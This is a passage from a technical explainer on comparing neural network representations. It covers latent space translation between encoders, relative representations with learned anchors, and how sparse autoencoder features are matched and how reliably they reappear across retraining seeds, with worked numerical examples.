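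Maiorca and colleagues also connected text encoders to image classifiers, using news articles and their accompanying pictures as paired anchors. Some image classifiers were more accurate with translated text than with the pictures they had been trained on, because the text encoders were better at this task and the translation preserved enough of that advantage.

### Reading a list back through another network's anchors

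A fitted map requires someone to have both networks' anchor activations at the same time. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, avoid this by going through the relative representation. The source turns an input into a list of similarities, and the receiver's side finds the vector that would have the same similarities to its own anchors. If r is the list and the rows of A are the receiver's anchors, scaled to length 1, the vector is

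y = A†r,

where A† is the pseudoinverse.

Suppose the receiver's latent space is the original one rotated by 90 degrees, so that its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Since the list is (0.6, 0.8), y must have a dot product of 0.6 with the first anchor and 0.8 with the second, so y = (−0.8, 0.6). This is the direction of (−4, 3), which is (3, 4) after the rotation.

The list contains no lengths, so the method takes a typical scale from the receiver's anchors. Losing the original lengths is usually harmless for a classifier, because multiplying its input by a positive number mostly changes its confidence without changing which class scores highest.

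The method still depends on angles. It centres both latent spaces to remove shifts, but it can't correct a shear. In an example without centring, where the sheared anchors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the list (0.6, 0.8) gives a vector about 12 degrees from the correct direction, (7, 4).

Anchors that point in nearly the same direction amplify small errors in the similarities. With anchors close to (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the second coordinate of y is 100 times the difference between the two similarities, so an error of 0.01 in one of them changes that coordinate by 1. Maiorca and colleagues therefore keep only anchors that are far enough apart in angle. They repeat the selection from different random starts and average the reconstructions, so anchors discarded in one selection can still contribute through another. In translations between image encoders, they got the best reconstructions by pruning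 fairly heavily and averaging over many selections.

### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

Svendsen and colleagues keep the relative representation but replace both the similarity function and the anchors. For an input's activation vector x and an anchor a, their whitened inner product is

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean of the network's activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Subtracting μ centres the cloud, and Σ⁻¹ evens out the stretched directions. Unlike cosine similarity, the whitened inner product keeps information about length.

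The shear does not change this similarity. Suppose the activations in the original space have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The similarities of (3, 4) to the two anchors are then 3 and 4. After the shear, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The similarity of (7, 4) to (1, 0) is 7 − 4 = 3, and its similarity to (1, 1) is 4.

The same holds for any invertible affine map. If a matrix M transforms the space, the centred vectors v and w become Mv and Mw, and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The matrices cancel:

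(Mv)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mw) = vᵀΣ⁻¹w.

In practice, Svendsen and colleagues mix the estimated covariance with a small amount of equal variance in all directions, because inverting a noisy estimate is unstable. This makes the cancellation only approximate.

They also learn the anchors, each of which is a weighted average of many inputs' activations:

1. Embed the same few thousand inputs with every encoder.
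2. Learn one table of averaging weights, using all the encoders except the one to be tested. Training favours anchors that cover the data, point in different directions and have similar lengths. One version also makes the lists for the same input agree across encoders.
3. Apply the same weights to the new encoder's activations to get its anchors.
4. Train a classifier on the whitened similarities from one of the earlier encoders.
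5. Use it unchanged on the new encoder's similarities.

Sharing the weights across networks makes the anchors correspond, and averaging reduces the effect of each input's peculiarities. If those peculiarities are independent, an equally weighted average of 100 inputs has a tenth of the error of a single input.

On the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, RexNet scored 53 to 57 with classifiers trained on other encoders under the original method. It scored 78 to 79 under the version of this method that compares encoders, and 82 with a classifier trained on its own activations. For French product reviews, scores rose from 67–69 to 92, against 94 for a French classifier. Svendsen and colleagues also matched sentences between small language models such as GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. The correct sentence ranked first in 82 to 96% of cases, compared with at most 10% under the original method, although the sentences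 came from templates.

Neither learned anchors nor the whitened inner product is enough alone. With cosine similarity, learned anchors did about as well as random ones. Random anchors combined with the whitened inner product often did worse than the original method. Svendsen and colleagues suspect that some random anchors lie close to the centre of the cloud of embeddings, where noise dominates the similarities.

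The comparison also gives the new method more data. Both methods use 300 anchors, but the learned anchors are averages over thousands of paired inputs, and performance levelled off only at 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. The original method needs only 300 pairs. A fairer comparison would also fit an affine map directly to the same thousands of pairs.

*ReLATE* treats the anchors as free vectors and adjusts them until images and their captions get similar lists. This requires training for each pair of encoders.

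### Matching without paired anchors

All these methods require knowing which point in one latent space corresponds to which point in the other. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, asked whether the shape of the two clouds is enough. They scale every vector to length 1 and look for the rotation or reflection R that maximises the average, over all pairs of a source point and a receiver point, of

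exp(−θ² / 2σ²),

where θ is the angle between the rotated source point and the receiver point. The score is high when dense regions of one cloud lie on dense regions of the other. The width σ starts large, so that only the overall shapes matter, and then shrinks until individual neighbours count.

They tested this on pairs of networks with identical architectures, using 1,024 images. They ran it from 50 random starts and kept the rotation with the highest score. The supervised baseline is a rotation fitted using the known match between the two networks' representations of each image. Latent Functional Maps is an earlier method that can also work without known matches.

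| Dataset | Rotation fitted on 1,024 pairs | New method, no pairs | Latent Functional Maps, no pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 96.8% | 96.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% | 1.4% |

On these simple datasets, the geometry alone nearly determines the right rotation. This can work only if the point cloud is asymmetric. If three equal clusters formed an equilateral triangle, six rotations and reflections would fit equally well, and five of them would mix up the classes.

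Many runs settle on such a false match, which is why the method needs many restarts. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that small changes to the settings had large effects they couldn't explain, and that finding a decent alignment takes about an hour. On CIFAR-10, matches with high scores usually also have high stitching accuracy, so one can often recognise a bad match without labels. For more complex latent spaces, such as those of CLIP or word embeddings, the method often still needs anchors. Many of those anchors can be wrong, though. On MNIST, accuracy hardly changed when up to 85% of them linked images of different digits.

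### What each method needs

Maiorca distinguishes methods that convert each latent space separately from methods that fit a map between two particular spaces. The first kind makes it easy to add another network, and the second can usually keep the existing decoder. Inverse relative projection has both advantages but assumes that angles agree between the spaces.

| Method | Paired examples in the experiments | Transformations it tolerates | Must the receiving part be retrained? |
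| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original relative representations | about 300 to 800 | rotation, uniform scaling | yes, once |
| Several similarity functions | mostly 1,280 | different for each function; none tolerates a shear | yes, once |
| Fitted rotation | about one per dimension, up to 2,000 | rotation, shift, rescaling of single coordinates | no |
| Fitted affine map | about one per dimension, up to 1,000 | any affine map | no |
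| Inverse relative projection | 768 | rotation, shift, uniform scaling | no, if it tolerates rescaled inputs |
| Learned anchors, whitened inner product | 5,000 to 10,000 for best results | approximately any invertible affine map | yes, once |
| Matching without pairs | none | rotation, uniform scaling | no |

Adding anchors improves stitching accuracy up to a point. When Cannistraci and colleagues stitched two image transformers on CIFAR-100 using cosine similarity, accuracy rose from 5% with 2 anchors to 59% with 100, 72% with 300 and 80% with 1,280, with no further gain at 2,000. Both encoders have 768 dimensions, so once the anchors span the latent space, another anchor adds no new information about an input's direction. Combining similarity functions raised accuracy by 8 percentage points with 100 anchors but only 3 with 1,280. A better similarity function or a better choice of anchors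 therefore helps most when there are few paired examples.

### What it means when a rotation is enough

A successful translation between latent spaces is stronger evidence that two networks are similar if the map is a rotation than if it is an affine map. In 768 dimensions, an affine map can usually fit 769 anchors perfectly whatever their targets, so such a fit is no evidence of similarity. Rotations preserve distances, so three anchors can be enough to rule one out, for instance if their distances from one another are 1, 1 and 1 in one network and 1, 1 and 1.5 in the other. If a rotation also maps new inputs correctly, the distances between those inputs are the same in both networks. An affine map could succeed even if differences in colour were huge in one latent space and tiny in the other.

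Maiorca and colleagues (2023) conclude that the transformation between pretrained encoders is mostly a rotation. But they rescaled every coordinate before fitting, so the rescaling and rotation together could also stretch the space along its axes. When they repeated the test with each vector scaled to length 1 instead, an affine map matched or beat the rotation on all nine datasets, by at most 6 points. A rotation is therefore a good approximation for these encoders, but some of its success in the first test came from the rescaling.

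Classification is also a lenient test, because a point can land some distance from its target and still be classified correctly. Maiorca and colleagues measured the distance directly in autoencoders. Translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with their targets after an affine map, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 after a rotation. They concluded that rotations do not fully account for the differences between these latent spaces, although results from two-dimensional autoencoders had first suggested that they might.

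Like agreement between relative representations, even an exact rotation is compatible with one network recognising digits by background colour and the other by shape.

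## When two sparse-autoencoder features count as the same feature

Model stitching and relative representations compare whole latent spaces. Researchers compare the dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out whether two networks use the same individual features. SAE features come in arbitrary order, so researchers have to decide which features to pair and how similar a pair must be to count as one shared feature.

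A feature has an encoder vector w, a bias b and a decoder direction d. With ReLU, its activation on a vector h is z = max(0, w·h + b). Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Aligned Training* that people use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer a model, and that it isn't clear which is the feature's true direction.

### Five criteria

Two features are usually counted as the same if their decoder directions have high cosine similarity, but this similarity can be high even for features that are active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, demonstrated this with altered copies of SAEs trained on image transformers. The copies kept every decoder direction but redistributed the encoder vectors and biases among the features. Each feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but removing a feature and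 removing its partner did not have similar effects on the network in any of 640 pairs.

Comparing encoder vectors tests whether two features detect the same pattern, but it ignores the bias. If w·h is 3, a feature with a bias of −1 is active and one with a bias of −5 is not. Different encoder vectors can also give the same activation on every input. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) do so if the first two coordinates of every activation vector are equal, although the cosine between the two encoder vectors is 0.

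A third criterion is the correlation between the two features' activations on the same text. It depends on the choice of text but not on coordinates, and it doesn't measure what the features write. It can also be high for features that represent different properties, if those properties occur together. In the coloured digits of Smith and colleagues, a feature for a red background and a feature for the shape of a 3 could be active on exactly the same images.

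One can also compare features by their verbal descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activate it. They scored each description by how well the model could use it to tell active from inactive examples, with guessing scoring 0.5. Across two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, one pair of features with a cosine similarity of 0.97 had nearly identical descriptions, both about adverbs such as "often". But two different features in a single SAE also had similar descriptions, both about punctuation marks. These descriptions scored 0.46 and 0.49, no better than guessing, so their similarity is not evidence that the features are similar.

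The last criterion is whether removing either feature changes the network in the same way. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from the activations at a layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change δ in the network's output. He did the same for its partner, giving a change δ′, and computed

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. The test isn't symmetric, because if one starts from the weaker feature, its partner's effect is twice as large and the error is 1.

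### How similar is similar enough?

A decoder cosine of 0.7 is a common threshold for calling two features the same. Li's test is much stricter, and a little algebra shows by how much. At the edited layer, the two features contribute z·d and z′·d′ to each token. If both directions have length 1, the same error computed at that layer is

Σ‖z′d′ − zd‖² / Σz² = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activations, and r is the size of the second list divided by the size of the first. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7, it is at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. To get down to 0.25, the product cρ must be at least 0.87.

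Li's results are consistent with this. In his three main settings, every pair that passed at the output had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7. Of the pairs with cosines that high, between 59% and 89% passed, depending on the setting. A threshold of 0.7 can therefore identify candidates, but meeting it doesn't show that an edit made with one feature can be repeated with the other.

The error at the edited layer is a better guide than the cosines. It led to the same result as the output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and measuring it takes less compute because it doesn't require running the later layers. But later layers can magnify a small difference. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, on images not used to select the pair.

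### Directions need a common latent space

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model encode and reconstruct vectors from the same latent space, so you can compare their feature directions using cosine similarity. This doesn't work for SAEs trained on different models. If one two-dimensional latent space is a copy of another rotated by 90 degrees, corresponding features have a cosine similarity of 0. If the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, cosine similarity is undefined.

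In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) run the same text through two language models and pair each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unbelievable" as one token and the other splits it into three, their activations can't be matched token by token.

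One can also use a stitch to translate one network's feature directions into the other's activation space before comparing them by cosine similarity. If the stitch multiplies activations by an invertible matrix M and adds a constant, a decoder direction d becomes Md, because adding d to any activation vector moves the stitch's output by Md, whatever the constant. An encoder vector w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw, whose dot product with Ma equals that of w with a for every activation vector a. For the shear that moves (x, y) to (x + y, y), a decoder direction of (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), but an encoder vector of (0, 1) stays the same. A low cosine similarity after translation could mean that the features differ or that the stitch is poor.

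Features are hard to compare even between layers of the same model. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions from distant layers aren't comparable because the SAEs learned to reconstruct different distributions of activations. They instead describe each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is. They represent both features' tokens by activation vectors from a single layer, then measure how far the weights of one feature would have to move to match those of the other. If one feature is active on "Paris" and "London" and another on "Rome" and "Madrid", they have no tokens in common, but the distance can still be small because the tokens have similar vectors. Whether such features should count as the same depends on how finely one wants to distinguish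 them.

### One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching

Once every pair of features has a similarity score, a matching rule decides which ones belong together. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in the first dictionary its most similar counterpart in the second, and several features may get the same counterpart. One-to-one assignment pairs every feature with a different partner. For dictionaries of equal size, it chooses the ordering π that maximises the total

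Σᵢ cos(fᵢ, g_π(i)).

The Hungarian algorithm finds this ordering efficiently, without trying every possibility.

Suppose one dictionary contains f₁ and f₂, the other contains g₁ and g₂, and the cosines are as follows.

| | g₁ | g₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| f₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching counts both f₁ and f₂ as shared, because each has a cosine of at least 0.85 with g₁. One-to-one assignment chooses the arrangement with the highest total cosine. Pairing f₁ with g₁ and f₂ with g₂ gives 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20, and the other arrangement gives 0.20 + 0.85 = 1.05. It therefore pairs f₂ with g₂, and f₂ is an orphan because their cosine is below the threshold.

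Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which dictionary we start from. If we start from the second, g₁ is shared but g₂ is an orphan, because its best cosine is 0.30. Half of the features are then shared, whereas all of them are when we start from the first.

One-to-one assignment can also miss a good match, because it maximises the total cosine similarity and not the number of pairs above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, f₁ has cosines of 0.75 with g₁ and 0.60 with g₂, and f₂ has cosines of 0.69 with g₁ and 0.10 with g₂. The highest total, 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29, comes from pairing f₁ with g₂ and f₂ with g₁. Both pairs fall below the threshold, so f₁ and f₂ are both counted as orphans, even though f₁ has a cosine of 0.75 with g₁.

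In practice, nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment mostly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by either rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference, though they consider one-to-one assignment more principled. Nearest-neighbour matching takes less computation and suits checking whether a given feature has any counterpart. One-to-one assignment is better for counting how many features have a counterpart of their own.

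Paulo and Belrose (2025) run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. Two features match only if both runs pair them and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The first version of the paper introduced the terms "shared" for features that match and "orphan" for the rest. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so a cut-off between them is less arbitrary than it would be if they were spread evenly.

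Some researchers report only the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour. An average of 0.6 could mean that every feature has a counterpart with a cosine of about 0.6, or that half have a perfect counterpart and the rest have a cosine of only 0.2.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for days of the week, while a larger one has a separate feature for each day. Both dictionaries describe the same concept, but a one-to-one rule can match the broad feature with only one of the narrow ones.

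Suppose n narrow features have directions at right angles to each other, and the broad feature's direction is their average. The broad direction then has a cosine of 1/√n with each narrow one. With two narrow features the cosine is 0.71, so nearest-neighbour matching at a threshold of 0.7 counts both as shared. With three it is 0.58, and all three count as orphans. Comparing activations instead of directions doesn't solve the problem, because the cosine between activations is also 1/√n if the broad feature is equally active on n equally large groups of tokens and each narrow feature is equally active on one group.

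Comparing a feature with a combination of features can show whether it has been split across several features in the other dictionary. Li tested two kinds of combination, adding up to eight features one at a time and fitting a weighted sum of the whole second dictionary. In one setting, 1,790 features passed with a single partner, 1,795 with up to eight partners, and 1,852 with the weighted sum. In every setting, at most 11 of the features whose original match had a cosine of 0.7 or lower passed with the weighted sum. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these experiments, but the dictionaries in each pair were the same size, so it could matter more between a small dictionary and a large one.

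Feature absorption is harder to detect. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a dictionary has a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature can also write the "starts with L" direction, so the general feature stays inactive on "lion". This makes the SAE sparser because one feature is active instead of two.

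Suppose the "starts with L" feature in one dictionary doesn't fire on "lion", because a separate "lion" feature carries the first-letter information, while the "starts with L" feature in another dictionary does. If "lion" accounts for 1% of the words that start with L and the two general features are otherwise identical, the cosine between their activations is √0.99, or about 0.995. Their decoder directions match, they would have the same description, and removing either has almost the same effect on average. Only a test on "lion" would reveal the difference. The two "lion" features could also be matched by mistake. If one writes only a "lion" direction and the other writes an equal mixture of "lion" and "starts with L", with those two directions at right angles, the cosine between what they write is 0.71. They would count as the same feature under a threshold of 0.7, although removing the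 second also removes information about the first letter and removing the first does not.

### Ruling out accidental agreement

A matching score means little without a baseline from unrelated features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, but the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14, because there are so many to choose from. An average nearest-neighbour score should therefore be compared with 0.14, not 0. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every score with the value for random dictionaries. In its low-compute experiments, the similarity of decoder directions was within 1.5% of that value, although training appeared to have finished, judging by the reconstruction error.

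Random pairing is a useful control because it keeps the real features and changes only how they are paired. When Li shuffled the partners among trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed the removal test. Lan and colleagues also compare their results with randomly paired features. A score above this baseline shows that the pairing contains some information, but most of the pairs could still be poor matches.

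Cosines can also be high because the vectors all lie far from the origin in the same direction. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured this effect on representative activation vectors that some SAEs use as starting directions. For Pythia-160M, subtracting the mean reduced their average cosine from 0.362 to 0.002.

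The proportion of shared features also depends on the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising it reduced the number of stable features for every type of SAE, though the ranking of the types stayed the same. A study should therefore state its threshold and preferably report results for several. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, counts near-duplicate features within a dictionary at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

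The two SAEs must also start from independent random weights. Otherwise, their features may match because training didn't move them far from a shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung found this problem in earlier results for archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from a fixed set of representative data points. The runs had started with identical decoder directions, so their dictionaries matched perfectly before training. When archetypal SAEs started from random weights instead, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was still about 0.35 after training, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung recommend tracking this distance throughout training to see whether the dictionaries converge.

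The same problem may affect Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped Balagansky and colleagues match features between neighbouring layers. Those matches may still be correct, but checking them would require SAEs with independent seeds.

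SAE features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found plausible automatic explanations for SAE features of transformers with random weights. This is probably because even an untrained transformer gives different words different activation vectors, so an SAE can still learn a feature for "lion". Two untrained models could then have "lion" features with matching explanations and correlated activations, but the match would reflect only the text they were given.

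Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2. Explanations for its features could still score highly, but far fewer features reappeared across SAE seeds than in the trained model, and this held over a wide range of thresholds. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one helps separate what the network learned from what was already in its input.

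## Do the same features return when a sparse autoencoder is retrained?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed is the cleanest test of whether its features come from the network or from the SAE's training run. The network and the text stay the same, so neither can cause a difference, and the two SAEs' feature directions can be compared directly. If a network is built from a definite set of features and SAEs find them, two runs should give the same features in a different order. A feature that doesn't return when only the seed changes is a poor candidate for a feature shared by different networks.

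### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Under a strict rule, which counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same feature in the other run, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%.

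They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So some features return reliably and others hardly ever do. More runs would probably not change this result much, because the share of features found in only one run fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero.

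The features active most often tended to appear in all nine runs, and the rarest in only one. Features found in more runs also had better descriptions on average, but many features found in only one run were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses patterns that another run would have found.

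Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local minima (solutions that no small change to the weights can improve). Their conclusion holds for the learned features as a whole, but it is less convincing for those that return in every run, which might still reflect something definite in the network.

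### Ninety-six runs

To measure how reliably each feature returns, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. They took one SAE as a reference and gave each of its features a reappearance rate,

p = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95.

The average rate was about 75%, much higher than the 42% on Pythia. But the SAEs had half as many features, the model and layer type were different, and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

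The rate varied widely between features. About 52% were stable, defined here as a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05. The other 38% fell between these cut-offs, though relatively few were near the middle.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Typical descriptions of unstable features mention spelling, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, while a typical stable feature responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

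Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by masking features, which means setting their activations to zero:

1. Mask N randomly chosen stable features and reconstruct GPT-2's activations from the rest.
2. Measure how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction still explains.
3. Put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.
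4. Repeat with 4N unstable features.

The experiment masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable ones are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Even so, masking the unstable features did little damage, much less than masking the stable ones. Most of what the SAE captures about GPT-2's computation is therefore in features that return when it is retrained.

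However, this is an average over ordinary text. A feature active on one token in a million barely affects the average loss, but it could be the one that someone studying a rare behaviour is looking for.

### Important features that don't return

A second experiment seems to contradict the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one alone worsens the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

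They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that some models produce in a few coordinates on a few tokens. These values made a single direction account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction accurately but can do so in many ways.

Suppose the dominant direction is the first axis and the SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) can do this with an activation of 10. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, each with an activation of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training limits only the number of active features, so it does not favor the single feature if the pair fits within that limit, and training with another seed may produce a different pair.

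Such features look important because removing one leaves its partner uncancelled. In the example, removing the first of the pair leaves (5, −6.67), whose large second coordinate should not be there. Delisle and Tan isolated this loss of cancellation in four models and found that it alone reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. These features made up only about 1% of the dictionary but filled the top of the ranking.

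Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalizing the total size of the activations also works, because it favors the single feature, which needs a total of 10, over the pair above, which needs 16.7. This penalty raised the match rate for GPT-2's top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed reconstruction or sparsity.

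The dominant direction probably had less effect on Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment. Their SAEs explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, whereas Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6%, mostly because one direction was very large and easy to reconstruct. The dominant direction also doesn't explain instability in general, since even with that direction removed, only 44 to 68% of all features had a match.

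### Two dictionaries for one plane

Some features may fail to return because the data don't favour one set of directions over another. Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle, so that its activations spread evenly around a plane. One SAE might learn three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

Another might learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees:

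(0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87).

Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of each dictionary, so both can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active features. The first dictionary represents (1, 0) using only its first feature, while the second uses the sum of its first and third. For (−1, 0), the second dictionary uses one feature and the first uses two. The two dictionaries perform equally well when averaged over the circle, and which one training finds depends on the seed.

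No feature in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 all six are orphans, and a label such as "early morning" doesn't carry over from one dictionary to the other. But both dictionaries span the same plane, so removing that plane from the activations has the same effect whichever dictionary one uses to find it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They took the unstable features from one run, found the subspace that best captures their directions, and measured how well it captures the unstable features from another run. That subspace captured them almost as well as the second run's own subspace did, even though hardly any individual features matched.

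The shared region is large. Its effective dimension, which discounts directions that contribute little, is about 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random vector has, on average, 60% of its squared length in a subspace with 60% of the dimensions, so a good deal of overlap would occur by chance. The two runs' subspaces are nearly equal, which is stronger evidence that the runs agree at the level of subspaces, but it doesn't show which small groups of features, if any, are interchangeable in the way the two clock dictionaries are.

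*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is within its own dictionary helps predict whether the feature will return in another run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this measure ranked them correctly 81 to 86% of the time, depending on how many seeds were used to label the features. How often a feature is active was a much weaker predictor, at about 61%. A researcher with one SAE can therefore make a reasonable guess about which features to trust without training more.

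### Dictionary size, training length and sparsity

Large dictionaries are less reproducible than small ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) retrained SAEs of three sizes, once each, on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They then counted one-to-one matches between decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.7.

| Features in the dictionary | Active at once | Matched after retraining | Share matched |
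| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the dictionary grows, the share of features matched across retrained autoencoders falls, but the number of matched features rises from 470 to 17,856.

The SAEs in the table differ in more than size. The largest also has twice as many features active at once. All three trained for the same number of steps, but an average feature is active on one text in 16 in the smallest SAE and one in 512 in the largest, so each feature in the largest had about 1/32 as many examples to learn from. Some of the drop may therefore reflect too little training per feature.

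Training length affects how many features return. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tracks the share of features that have a counterpart at a strict cosine threshold of 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 features, the share between seeds rose during training to about 20% after 200 million activations. When the SAEs instead made many passes over a sample of only 12,288 activations, the share was about 0.004%. A low match rate can thus result from too little training data, so it is not evidence about the network until one rules this out.

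More training does not seem to eliminate unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The proportion of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The proportion of stable features was still rising at the largest budget, but more and more slowly.

The rule that enforces sparsity has a large effect too. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 features.

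| Sparsity rule | Active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

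HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. HierarchicalTopK and ReLU autoencoders are more stable than TopK ones but reconstruct the activations less well. However, JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features, so greater stability does not always require worse reconstruction.

In TopK autoencoders, allowing more features to be active at once improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable across retraining. Paulo and Belrose found an effect in the same direction on Pythia. The loss of stability can be large. *Neighbor Crowding* reports that 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once and 56% with 128, but almost none with 256.

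Researchers disagree about whether TopK is less stable than ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues say it is, as do Paulo and Belrose, who also cite earlier reports of more than 90% sharing for smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. But Brzozowski and Chung note that Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent in their chosen settings. One possible reason is dead features, which are not active on any input. Nothing makes these features converge, so the result can depend on how many each SAE has and whether the comparison counts them.

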